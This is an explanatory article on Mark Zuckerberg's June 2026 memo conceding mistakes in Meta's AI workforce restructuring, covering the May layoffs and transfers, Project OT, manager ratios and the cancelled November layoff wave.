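# Mark Zuckerberg's June 2026 admission of mistakes in Meta's AI restructuring

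## Meta before the 2026 restructuring

On 12 June 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told employees in a memo that the company had "made mistakes" in reorganising its workforce around artificial intelligence (AI). Three weeks earlier Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and moved about 7,000 others into AI work. Together the layoffs and transfers affected about a fifth of the workforce, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). Reuters saw Zuckerberg's memo and reported its contents the same day in *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (Paul and Babu, 2026). Meta declined to comment.

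### What Meta sells and who controls it

Meta gives its apps away and sells advertising in them. An average of 3.56 billion people a day used at least one of the apps in March 2026. Meta (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $56.3 billion, of which $55.0 billion, or about 98%, came from advertising. A small part of the rest came from Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Reality Labs took in $2.2 billion in 2025 and lost $19.2 billion, but Meta as a whole made an operating profit of $83.3 billion that year (Meta, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the division's losses since late 2020 at about $80 billion. Meta had therefore spent years funding one of Zuckerberg's long-term bets from its advertising profits before it made a much larger one in AI.

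Zuckerberg can make such bets because he controls the company's votes. The Class A shares that ordinary investors buy carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, so he has a majority of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the stock. Shareholders who disliked the AI spending or the layoffs could sell their shares, but they could not vote him out. Meta plans to add a third class of shares, with no votes, in January 2027. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), the new shares would help pay for investments, acquisitions and staff without changing the existing voting structure.

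### Headcount and the layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Meta hired quickly during the pandemic. On 30 September 2022 it had 87,314 employees, 28% more than a year earlier, and in its results of 26 October Meta (2022) forecast that it would end 2023 with about the same number. Two weeks later, on 9 November, Zuckerberg announced that the company would lay off 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce. He had assumed that the pandemic surge in online commerce would be permanent and had raised spending to match. *Mark Zuckerberg takes the blame for failing to spot the post-pandemic downturn* (Ortutay, 2022) quotes his letter to employees: "Unfortunately, this did not play out the way I expected." The June 2026 memo was therefore not his first admission of this kind, since in 2022 he had already said that he had misjudged demand.

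Meta's headcount was 86,482 on 31 December 2022, slightly below September's figure, though press accounts often call it the peak. Meta (2023) noted that the December count still included most of the 11,000 people laid off in November. The number at work by then was closer to 76,000.

Zuckerberg made the "Year of Efficiency" Meta's management theme for 2023 and announced a further 10,000 job cuts that March. By the end of the year Meta had 67,317 employees, 22% fewer than a year before, and Meta (2024) declared the layoffs complete. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, rose from 25% in 2022 to 35% in 2023. The layoffs explain only part of that gain. They helped keep total costs nearly flat, at $87.7 billion in 2022 and $88.2 billion in 2023, while revenue grew by $18 billion as the advertising market recovered.

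Meta then grew again, and its headcount was back above 72,000 in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Meta tops revenue targets but warns of ‘significant’ cap ex spending* (Hays, 2024). It reached 78,865 at the end of 2025, by which time Meta had refilled somewhat more than half of the posts it had shed. Headcount was down to 77,986 on 31 March 2026, after two smaller rounds of cuts that quarter. *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that these affected about 1,500 people in Reality Labs in January and roughly 700 across several units in March.

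Meta had about 67,500 employees left after the May 2026 layoffs, almost exactly as many as after its year of efficiency. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees on 30 June, but that number still included about 8,000 people affected by the May cuts. Fortune (2026) had earlier given a higher estimate of 71,000, based on the December headcount.

Meta's finances were much stronger before the second episode, though. In the autumn of 2022 its revenue was falling and its operating margin had dropped to 20%, whereas in the first quarter of 2026 revenue was up 33% on the year before and the margin was 41%. A slump in advertising could not explain layoffs that spring. Reuters' sources said in March 2026 that Meta wanted to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure and prepare for a company in which AI did more of the work, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) relayed.

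### The turn to AI in 2025

Both motives go back to decisions Zuckerberg made in mid-2025. That June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels data used to train AI models. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal. With the purchase, Meta's quarterly spending on stakes in unlisted companies rose from about $100 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $15.1 billion in the second.

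Wang took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division that develops the company's leading AI models. "Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost any intellectual task. Zuckerberg's goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone", meaning that each user would have such a system to help with their own aims. Gerut (2025) reported that July in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations* that Zuckerberg spoke of an "elite, talent-dense team".

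Zuckerberg recruited some of the division's staff himself, approaching people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories by email and WhatsApp. Some offers reached $100 million in total pay, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the trade publication CFO Dive. Meta hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers over a few months, then froze hiring in the division in August. The preference for small groups of very highly paid people spread beyond the division. The term "talent-dense" appeared again in a planning document for Project OT, Meta's 2026 plan for smaller teams of people overseeing AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

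Meta's spending plans for 2026 followed from the same choice. In January the company told investors that infrastructure would account for most of the year's growth in expenses. Employee compensation would be the second-largest contributor, because of pay for technical talent, particularly in AI. Meta was preparing to employ fewer people while spending more on some of them.

The new division took longer to produce results. Zuckerberg said it was "off to a great start" in the quarterly results that Meta (2025) published in October 2025, and its first model came out in the spring of 2026. But Meta did not launch Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the results that Meta (2026) published in October, until the third quarter of 2026. A frontier model is among the most capable in existence. By Zuckerberg's description, then, Meta had not yet released one when it rearranged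 a fifth of its workforce around AI in May.

### Terms used at Meta

An AI agent carries out tasks of many steps on a computer with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers questions. Given a bug report, for example, an agent might find the faulty code, rewrite it, test the result and send the change to an engineer for approval. Meta's plans for 2026 depended on agents because a company can use AI to shrink a team only if the AI can finish whole pieces of the team's work.

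Training data are the examples from which an AI model learns. They are mostly text for a model that writes, but for an agent meant to operate a computer they can also include records of what people clicked and typed, and in what order. Skilled employees are a good source of such examples, and of the problems and reference answers that developers use to test whether a system has learned.

Meta formed Applied AI Engineering, a unit of about 6,500 engineers and product managers, in March 2026 to make data and tests for its AI models. Paul and Babu noted that the unit's ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers reportedly reached 50:1. A manager who spent half an hour a week talking with each of 50 reports would need 25 hours for those conversations.

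By April 2026, Meta expected capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets, which for Meta are mostly data centers and the chips inside them. Meta's figure also includes repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying in instalments. It generally excludes wages, though these are paid from the same cash. A company usually charges wages against its profit in the period when the employee does the work, but spreads the cost of a data center over the years it uses the building.

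### Events from January to August 2026

Reuters reporters established much of the sequence of events from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* summarises their investigation.

- **January:** Zuckerberg and his senior executives devise Project OT at a retreat in Hawaii.
- **January:** Meta cuts about 1,500 jobs in Reality Labs.
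- **March:** Meta forms Applied AI Engineering.
- **13 March:** Reuters reports that Meta is planning to lay off 20% or more of its staff; Meta calls the report "speculative".
- **April:** Meta tells employees that it will lay off a tenth of them on 20 May.
- **18 May:** Janelle Gale, Meta's head of personnel, announces the transfer of 7,000 employees to AI work.
- **19 May:** Zuckerberg calls off planning for a second round of layoffs in November.
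- **20 May:** Meta lays off about 8,000 people.
- **12 June:** Zuckerberg admits mistakes in a memo to all employees.
- **July:** Zuckerberg tells a staff meeting that AI agents have not advanced as fast as he expected.
- **26 August:** Reuters publishes its investigation of Project OT.

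## What Zuckerberg conceded and promised in the June memo

### How the memo became public

Zuckerberg sent the memo on a Friday, and the public learned its contents through the press. No outlet appears to have published the full text. Paul and Babu quoted four passages, about 75 words, and paraphrased the rest. Meta has not disputed that the memo is genuine, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Orders Surviving Meta Staff to Have Fun*.

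Other outlets covered the memo within days, but several, including Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*, took their quotations from the Reuters report, so they do not confirm it independently. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, quotes phrases that Reuters did not, and Gadget Review's *Mark Zuckerberg Orders His Employees Have Fun Again* adds the dates of an event Zuckerberg announced.

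Zuckerberg seems fairly unlikely to have been more specific in the memo's unpublished passages, because two reporters with access to the memo had good reason to print any admission that a particular decision was wrong.

### The concession and its explanation

Zuckerberg wrote that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more", and gave "the complexity of these changes" as the reason. Paul and Babu took "these changes" to mean the AI transformation of Meta's workforce, which includes the number of people laid off, the choice of whom to lay off, the transfer of 7,000 others, the design of the new units, and how Meta told people about it all. In the published passages, he did not say which of these had gone wrong.

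Zuckerberg also did not say who was responsible. "We" could mean him, the executives who planned the restructuring with him in January, or Meta as a whole. The ambiguity matters more because he holds a majority of Meta's votes, and nobody could have carried out the plan over his objection.

Zuckerberg also weakened the concession by predicting further mistakes. He was treating errors as a normal part of a change this large, and employees could not learn from that sentence what Meta planned to do differently next time.

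Zuckerberg attributed the mistakes to the complexity of the restructuring and the speed of AI, which he said was changing the world "in ways that are out of our control". The pace of AI research is largely outside any one company's control, but Meta created most of the complexity itself by choosing to lay off or transfer about a fifth of its workforce at nearly the same time. It could have moved fewer people or made the changes in stages.

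Zuckerberg had also known about the uncertainty beforehand. Business Chief's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that he told employees in April that he wished he had a "crystal ball plan" for the next three years but thought nobody had one. He went ahead in May anyway. Uncertainty can explain why some of Meta's guesses turned out badly, but a manager who knows he is guessing has a reason to keep the stakes low or make sure he can undo the decision. Zuckerberg argued in the memo that Meta had made sure it could undo its decision.

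### The transfers as a safeguard

Zuckerberg argued that creating new AI roles had allowed Meta to "shrink the size of teams" because, if it made mistakes in some places, it "could transfer some people back". Suppose Meta moves five engineers from a 20-person product team to AI work. If the remaining 15 cannot keep up, Meta can return some of the five, who already know the code and their colleagues. If it had laid off all five, it would have to recruit and train replacements or persuade former employees to come back. A transfer is therefore easier to reverse than a layoff, which gives a company some reason to prefer transfers when it is unsure how small its teams can be.

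This is a reasonable defence of the 7,000 transfers, but not of the 8,000 layoffs. If Meta had laid off too many people from a team, it could move in transferred employees from other teams, but it could not simply reassign the people who had left the company.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's description of the new roles as "important". Returning these employees to their old teams would set the AI work back, unless Meta could spare them, in which case they were partly a reserve. Zuckerberg presented the option to reverse the transfers as an additional benefit of the new roles, and he may well have thought both the AI work and the reserve were worth having. Employees who had lost jobs they liked could still reasonably wonder which of the two was the reason for their own transfer.

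Zuckerberg had earlier told employees that the job cuts had nothing to do with Meta's reorganisation of its teams around an "AI-native" structure or its plans for autonomous agents, according to Business Chief. He described computing infrastructure and people as the company's two major costs. In the June memo, he tied smaller teams directly to the new AI roles. The two statements are compatible if he meant only that transfers had made the teams smaller. If he also meant layoffs, his account had changed. The sentence Reuters quoted fits either reading.

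### Whether the layoffs were among the mistakes

The published passages do not show that Zuckerberg thought the layoffs themselves were wrong. Every remedy he offered was for people who still worked at Meta. Reuters reported no apology to those who had left, no offer to rehire any of them, and no statement that Meta had cut too many jobs.

Some coverage went further than Zuckerberg's words. The summary at the top of *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta ‘Made Mistakes’* (Small, 2026) says he "owned up to the chaos caused by May’s layoffs". The article itself makes a weaker claim, calling the memo "a rare mea culpa. Sort of." An employee could reasonably count the layoffs among "these changes", but Zuckerberg did not single them out.

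His most specific admission concerned managers. He said Meta had noted concerns about the growing number of people each manager had to oversee and planned to scale back the practice. According to the Reuters report, this is the only part of the restructuring he promised to reverse, so it is the only mistake that can be identified from a promised fix. He also said Meta would look for new roles for employees it had moved to training AI models, but that does not necessarily concede that moving them was a mistake.

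The concession was a real one, because Zuckerberg had presented the practice to investors as strategy in January. On Meta's earnings call that month, he spoke of "elevating individual contributors and flattening teams", Business Chief reports. A flat organisation has few layers of management, so each manager supervises more people. Decisions pass through fewer hands and the company pays fewer managers, but employees have less access to their manager. Business Chief quotes James Stanier, chief technology officer of the veterinary business at the software company Nordhealth, on ratios like 50:1. Stanier argued that information can no longer flow through a manager with that many reports, and that a company that insists on it creates "the worst bottleneck in the organisation".

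In the parts of the memo that Reuters reported, Zuckerberg did not set a new ratio. Reuters gave 50:1 as the upper end in its own background on Applied AI Engineering. Meta could have reduced that to 30:1, still very high, and truthfully said that it had scaled the practice back.

### The promises

Paul and Babu reported five undertakings.

| Subject | What Zuckerberg told employees | Number or date |
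|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Meta does not expect more company-wide layoffs | By the end of 2026 |
| People moved to training AI models | Meta will try to find new roles for them | None |
| Managers | Meta plans to scale back the widening of their oversight duties | None |
| Team-building | Meta plans higher budgets for offsites (team meetings away from the office) and corporate events | None |
| Hackathon | Meta is organising a large event at which teams work together on its latest models | July 2026 |

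At a hackathon, employees set aside their usual work for a few days to build prototypes together. Gadget Review dates Meta's hackathon to 14–16 July and reports that Zuckerberg also promised to rebuild the company's "hacker culture", the informal, experimental way of working it was known for in its early years.

The hackathon and the event budgets were the easiest promises to keep, since Meta could arrange both on its own and their cost was trivial for a company planning at least $125 billion in capital spending that year. Finding new roles for the reassigned employees was harder because Meta had just made many of its teams smaller. Zuckerberg said only that the company would try. Reuters did not report how many people he had in mind, when they could expect to move, or whether they would have any choice about where they went.

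### How firm the assurance on layoffs was

Reuters paraphrased Zuckerberg's June statement about layoffs and described it as repeating an earlier assurance. He gave that assurance in his memo of 20 May, the day of the layoffs, writing that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" (Paul, 2026, *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*).

Because Zuckerberg stated only an expectation, he could have meant it in June, changed his mind and laid off thousands of people in October without breaking his word. If he had written that Meta *would not* carry out another company-wide layoff in 2026, employees could have held him to it whatever happened to the company or to AI.

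The assurance was also narrow. It covered only company-wide layoffs, and only for the rest of 2026, less than seven months from the date of the June memo. Meta could still have made cuts like those in Reality Labs that January, or dismissed people for poor performance, without contradicting Zuckerberg.

Employees noticed the wording immediately. Paul reports that some quoted "company-wide" and "expect" in comments under the May memo, and one remarked that things sometimes go "unexpectedly". Journalists were often less careful. Small wrote that Zuckerberg had "promised" an end to company-wide layoffs for the year, and TechRepublic's *Meta Layoffs Leave Employees Wary Despite Zuckerberg’s Reassurance* counted the May version as one of "two important promises". Star-Telegram's *Mark Zuckerberg sends another message to Meta employees*, by the financial site TheStreet, also treated his statement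 as a commitment but pointed out that he had not ruled out targeted cuts.

"Expect" is a slightly odd verb here, because people usually expect things they do not decide, and a company-wide layoff at Meta happens only if Zuckerberg approves it. His statement was therefore close to a declaration of intent that left him free to change his mind.

In June Zuckerberg explained why he would not promise more, saying "I don't want to overpromise". Paul and Babu placed this remark beside the assurance on layoffs, but the two may have been separate in the memo. He could have been talking about stability in general, as he also said he was "focused on providing as much stability as possible". Either way, employees had no firmer guarantee in June than in May, and they now had an explicit warning that later events might change it.

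The assurance did reflect a decision Zuckerberg had already made, though he would not commit to keeping to it. The day before he first gave the assurance, he had called off planning for a second round of layoffs due in November.

### What he said about Applied AI Engineering

Two of the five promises, one on new roles and one on managers, mattered especially to Applied AI Engineering. In the passages Reuters published, Zuckerberg did not say that Meta had been wrong to create the unit or that he would close it.

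Free Press Journal reports that Zuckerberg acknowledged in a memo that recent changes had "caused distress" and that Meta had made mistakes, which it planned to fix. The newspaper does not date the memo, but the admission and timing match those of the 12 June memo. The paper presents his words as a response to anger among the unit's employees, some of whom had complained to *Wired* about menial work they had not chosen.

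The newspaper's paraphrase makes Zuckerberg sound more resolute than the Reuters quotations do. A plan to fix mistakes presumably means that he has identified them, which the quoted words "almost certainly make more" do not imply. Without the full text, we cannot tell how strongly he put the point about fixing them, or whether he had anything in mind beyond the promises Reuters listed.

He also told employees that Meta still wanted to be the best workplace for "the most talented people in the world", almost the same goal he had set out on 20 May. He conceded problems in how Meta had carried out the restructuring but kept its purpose.

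### The letter of November 2022

Zuckerberg had been much more direct about his own part when he laid off 11,000 people in 2022. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees*, Zuckerberg (2022) wrote, "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." He explained he had predicted that the pandemic surge would last and had approved extra investment because of it. Revenue then fell far short of his forecast. Anyone with Meta's accounts could check most of this explanation.

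In the letter, Zuckerberg often wrote in the first person singular, using "I've decided" about the layoffs and "I made the decision" about the investments. He told the people who were leaving that he was "especially sorry". In the quoted passages of the June memo, he attributed the mistakes to "we" and did not apologize.

In 2022, too, Zuckerberg attributed the shortfall only partly to his own judgement. He wrote that "many people" had made the same prediction, and he listed an economic downturn, stronger competition and "ads signal loss" among the causes. Ads signal loss is the loss of data about people's online activity, which advertisers use to target ads. Ortutay linked it to Apple's privacy tools, which made it harder for Meta's apps to track people without their consent. Zuckerberg cited forces outside the company on both occasions, but in 2022 he also named a specific error of his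 own.

Some of the contrast comes from timing and audience. By November 2022, Zuckerberg could see in Meta's revenue how a forecast made early in the pandemic had turned out. When he wrote the June memo, the main restructuring of 2026 was only three weeks old, and he may not yet have known which decisions were wrong. Meta published the 2022 letter on its website, with a legal notice for investors at the end. Zuckerberg addressed much of it to people who were losing their jobs, and it set out their severance pay (in the United States, 16 weeks' base salary plus two weeks for each year of service) and health insurance. The June memo was an internal message to people who still worked at Meta, so an apology for reassigning them would have made sense, but not one for dismissing them.

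The two admissions also treated layoffs differently. In 2022 Zuckerberg identified Meta's earlier expansion as the mistake and presented the layoffs as part of the remedy, calling them "a last resort". In June 2026 he said, in far vaguer terms, that Meta had made mistakes in the restructuring itself, which included the layoffs. He had only just decided on that restructuring and was still defending it.

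The practical news for remaining employees was better in 2026 than in 2022. In 2022 Zuckerberg reduced budgets and perks, extended a hiring freeze, and introduced desk sharing for people who already worked mostly outside the office. He told employees to expect more cost-cutting in the coming months. His letter that year gave no assurance about further layoffs, and four months later he announced another 10,000 job cuts. In June 2026 he was raising budgets for events, and he gave employees a hedged forecast that there would be no more company-wide layoffs that year.

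### The memo of 20 May 2026

The June memo also differed from the one Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the layoffs in May. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*, judged that he had "hardened his tone" since 2022 and called the May memo "detached-sounding". In it Zuckerberg warned that "success isn't a given" in AI, which he called "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes". He argued that the companies that led in AI would define the next generation, and that Meta was transforming itself so that talented people could have the greatest impact there. In this account, the layoffs were a response to competition rather than the result of any misjudgment at Meta.

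The Star-Telegram read the same memo much more warmly, citing Zuckerberg's remark that saying goodbye to colleagues was always sad, and his line "I feel the weight of that", as evidence of "genuine discomfort". Business Insider published the May memo in full. The quotations are compatible, because Zuckerberg expressed regret that people were leaving without suggesting that he was wrong to dismiss them. The Star-Telegram article itself concluded that in May he was "not correcting a mistake" but "making a choice".

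The only fault he conceded that day was in communication. He wrote that Meta had not "been as clear as we aspire to be" and that he wanted to improve. He defended the new way of working, saying, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that employees appreciated being able to take "greater ownership" and to "execute their vision" without bureaucracy. By 12 June he was planning to give managers fewer people to oversee, which generally means having more managers, and he had admitted mistakes in the changes themselves as well as in how Meta explained them.

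He went further at a staff meeting reported on 2 July, saying that Meta's bets on the new structure "haven’t come to fruition yet" (Reuters, quoted in Marneedi, 2026, *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective*).

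## How the job cuts were planned and carried out

### Project OT

Meta's leaders began planning the restructuring five months before the June memo, at their annual retreat at Zuckerberg's compound in Hawaii. According to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (26 August 2026), Zuckerberg and his top executives devised Project OT there. They imagined an "AI native" Meta in which AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees.

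Some of the ideas predated the retreat. Alex Schultz, the chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product, visited Asia in 2025 and admired startups there that had built their organisation charts around AI. Meta executives also commissioned research into such companies and set up pilot projects. According to The Next Web, Gleit later told Reuters that many of the ideas were "bottom-up" and that practices in Meta's Singapore office had inspired some teams in the United States.

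An internal post called the AI-Native Playbook described the structure Meta wanted. "Pods" of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". Each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people with help from personnel staff and "AI systems", a phrase Meta declined to explain.

Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. The playbook implied even larger cuts in places. Replacing 20 people with a single pod of five would remove 75% of them, though a large team could split into several pods.

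In *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, argues that a team needs at least six engineers to share on-call duty, the job of responding to faults at any hour. A pod of five is too small even if all five are engineers. Holidays and illness also disrupt a small team more, and people who leave take knowledge of the code with them. Orosz accepts that small teams can decide faster and that AI startups do well with them. But those startups grew slowly from nothing, whereas Meta planned to shrink large teams within a year.

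The planning documents divided the restructuring into two "waves", one in May and one in November. Meta would offer some employees roles in new units, lay off others, close vacancies and push out people it considered poor performers. One personnel executive projected that the layoffs would be at least as large as the cuts of 2022 and 2023, which Reuters put at around 25% of the company. A quarter of Meta's staff at the end of 2025 was nearly 20,000 people.

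### How far Project OT was a plan

Katie Paul's investigation drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company. The two waves appear in planning documents, and two people familiar with the project described the 60% scenarios. Meta confirmed both. The projection of 25% or more came from only one executive, and Meta said its leaders had cancelled the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs. Orosz guesses that Meta planned to lay off 30% to 40% of the company.

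Meta told Reuters that it had asked some teams to do "a scenario planning exercise" on the effects of redeployments, vacancy closures and cuts, according to Outlook Business. It said the exercise excluded several major units, but would not name the units included. It also said it had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company. Politis reports that, according to Meta, the scenarios always included the option of moving people instead of laying them off.

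A team can shrink by 60% without 60% of its members losing their jobs. For example, if a team goes from 20 people to eight because seven move to AI units and Meta lays off five, the layoffs affect 25% of the original team.

Still, the planning was more than an "exercise". Meta carried out the first wave of cuts in the month its planners had chosen. It closed thousands of vacancies, transferred 7,000 people, and had introduced pods in at least 11 units by June. The second wave and the most drastic team cuts remained hypothetical.

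The documents also appear to conflict with Zuckerberg's assurance to employees that the job cuts were unrelated to the "AI-native" reorganisation, because Meta's leaders planned the two together in Project OT. He may have meant that Meta needed the savings whatever structure it chose, but employees who heard him would not have guessed that the cuts and the reorganisation were part of one plan.

### What employees knew before May

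The public first heard of large layoffs on 13 March, when Reuters reported that Meta was planning to cut 20% or more of its staff, which would have meant more than 15,000 people. Reuters's three sources said Meta had not decided the date or size of the cuts. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the story "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches" (CGTN, 2026).

Stone's answer was defensible if read narrowly, since nobody had fixed the numbers. But it was misleading, because Project OT was about two months old by then and senior executives had already told other leaders to start planning cuts. A talking-points document from the period, which Reuters saw, told senior managers to prepare their staff for roles that would "evolve" because of AI.

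Meta's leaders then said nothing to employees about layoffs for more than a month. Many employees began replying to executives' posts on Workplace, the company's internal network, with pictures of elephants, a reference to "the elephant in the room."

On 17 April Reuters reported a more definite plan for Meta to lay off 10% of its staff, about 8,000 people, in late May and make further cuts in the second half of the year. Meta declined to comment, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026).

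Six days later Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, confirmed the first part in a memo to all employees. Meta would lay off around 10% of the company on 20 May and close about 6,000 open roles. Gale wrote that she would normally have waited until more details were ready, but "since this has leaked, I want to share what I can right now". Business Today's *Letting go of meaningful contributors* (2026) prints the memo in full, and *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the published text was accurate.

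Gale said Meta was making the layoffs to run more efficiently and "to offset the other investments we're making". Wagner and Ford (2026), in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*, took the second reason as a reference to AI spending. Gale did not mention AI agents or the plan to have them do employees' work.

She also did not mention a second wave. Business Today reported that one might cut another 10% of the workforce, while Quartz (2026) cited a Fox Business report that neither its timing nor its scale was settled. The Fox Business report fits better with Meta's August statement about the second wave's size, although the planning documents did specify a month for it. Two waves of 10% would have totaled roughly the 20% that Reuters reported in March.

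Gale acknowledged that her memo left people with "nearly a month of ambiguity". Employees did not know who would lose their jobs on 20 May or whether more cuts would follow. At a company meeting in late April, Zuckerberg linked the cuts to the cost of AI and did not rule out more before the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, took questions from employees the week before the layoffs. He told them "It's all bad" and said he was "not going to try to sugarcoat that", according to a recording described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026).

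### The smaller cuts of January and March

Meta had already made smaller cuts in 2026, and news outlets count them differently. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta cut about 1,500 people from Reality Labs in January, which is a tenth of the division's roughly 15,000 employees. Quartz puts the January cuts at 10% to 15% of the division, which could mean as many as 2,250 people.

The number of rounds is also uncertain. IBTimes UK, citing the magazine *Inc.*, calls the May layoff the fourth of the year. WARNTracker's *Get Meta/Facebook layoff data* lists a 2 February notice covering 52 jobs in Sunnyvale, California. Someone might have counted those cuts as a separate round, but they could equally have been a late part of January's.

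Dates add to the confusion, because workers in the United States often stay on the payroll for weeks after learning that they will lose their jobs. Meta notified California and Washington of 366 layoffs on 30 and 31 March, according to LayoffTracker, a website that collects such notices. Those jobs ended between 8 and 29 May. A count by final day of employment would therefore put part of the March round in May, the same month as the much larger layoff that Meta announced in April.

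### The "20% of the workforce" figure

On 18 May, two days before the layoffs, Gale told employees in a second memo that Meta would move 7,000 people to new AI work and eliminate managerial roles, and that many units would adopt flatter structures with smaller teams. She predicted that Meta would become more productive and that employees would find their work "more rewarding", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts*.

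In *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document*, Reuters calculated that the layoffs and transfers together would affect about 20% of the workforce. Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March. Laying off a tenth of them, about 7,800 people, and transferring 7,000 would affect about 14,800, or 19%. The share is also 19% with the rounder figure of 8,000 layoffs.

Meta's restructuring affected about 20% of its staff, but nearly half of these people kept a job at the company. In March, Reuters had suggested that layoffs alone would reach 20%, about twice the share that Meta eventually dismissed.

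The calculation excludes the 6,000 vacancies. Including them would bring the total to almost 21,000, or 27% of the March headcount, but would mix people with empty posts. Closing a vacancy does not put an employee out of work, but it leaves a team without a colleague it expected and gives people who have just lost their jobs fewer internal openings to apply for.

### The cancelled November wave

Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave on the night of 19 May, according to one internal document that Reuters reviewed. All the layoffs due the next day still went ahead, as did the transfers and the new pods.

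Reuters could not establish why he changed his mind, and Meta declined to make him available for comment. The investigation describes three pressures on him at the time. Employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the expected productivity gains, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its AI spending.

Several outlets presented these circumstances as the causes of the reversal. Engadget wrote in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* that the problem was that "the AI wasn't good enough". In its opening summary, Politis attributed the reversal to employee backlash and disappointing AI results, but it noted at the end of the article that Reuters had been unable to determine the reason.

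Disappointment with the agents is a plausible explanation. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that agents had fallen short of his expectations for at least the previous four months, since about March, so he may well have had doubts by May. But the productivity figures that reporters quote most often come from a post Bosworth wrote in June, after the decision. Zuckerberg may have seen earlier versions of the figures, though nobody has shown that he did or that they changed his mind.

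The revolt might better explain the timing. On 20 May Zuckerberg told the remaining employees in a memo that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs that year. He could hardly have written that while his staff were planning another round for November, so he had to decide whether to cancel it before he sent the memo. That would explain why he decided that night, whatever his reason for cancelling.

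Pressure from investors seems the weakest of the three explanations. Shareholders worried about the cost of AI would normally have welcomed the savings from a second layoff. They could have indirectly influenced Zuckerberg by making him doubt the whole bet on agents, but there is no evidence of that.

Reuters also could not find out what Meta now plans for its workforce. According to the document, Zuckerberg stopped the planning for November, but he could restart it.

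### 20 May

Meta emailed the people it was laying off in three groups at 4 a.m. local time, starting in Singapore, followed by Britain and the United States, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Gale had said in April that the emails would go to both work and personal accounts, and asked employees to check that Meta had their personal addresses.

At 4 a.m. on Wednesday in Singapore, it was 1 p.m. on Tuesday in California. If Reuters meant night in California, Zuckerberg cancelled the November wave after the first employees had learned that they were losing their jobs.

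Gale had told employees to work from home that Wednesday, so Meta's offices were mostly empty. That Monday, some people had collected free snacks and laptop chargers in case they did not return. Hundreds of employees in New York planned to meet for drinks on the eve of the layoffs to "commiserate or celebrate, pick your poison", according to an invitation quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Meta spokesperson Erica Sackin confirmed that day that everyone affected had received notice. She would not tell Ruwitch which teams were growing or shrinking (*Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026).

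### Which jobs Meta cut

US federal law and several state laws require large employers to warn state authorities before a mass layoff. LayoffTracker lists notices from Meta for 3,270 jobs in California and 1,395 in Washington state. Of the California jobs, 2,212 were in Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters. The two states' total of 4,665 is about 58% of the roughly 8,000 jobs that Meta cut worldwide.

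Separate New York notices cover 1,160 jobs at three Manhattan offices (417, 389 and 354). With these, the three states account for about 5,800 jobs, nearly three-quarters of the total. The rest were in other states or abroad.

IBTimes UK's *Meta Layoffs Reveal Managers And Engineers Paid The Highest Price For AI* gives a breakdown by job title for California and Washington.

| Job title | Layoffs in California and Washington |
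|---|---|
| Managers | More than 1,400 |
| Software engineers who manage nobody | Close to 1,000 |
| Data scientists | 419 |
| Product management | 301 |
| Marketing | Fewer than 100 |
| Sales | Fewer than 50 |

Managers made up about 30% of those laid off. Meta almost certainly cut them more heavily than other employees, because if they were also 30% of its workforce, each would have had only two or three people to manage. The first row may include some people who supervise nobody but have "manager" in their title. The engineering figures are clearer. Nearly half of the managers, almost 700, were software engineering managers. Meta therefore laid off roughly seven engineering managers for every ten engineers below them, a far higher ratio than any company has in its workforce.

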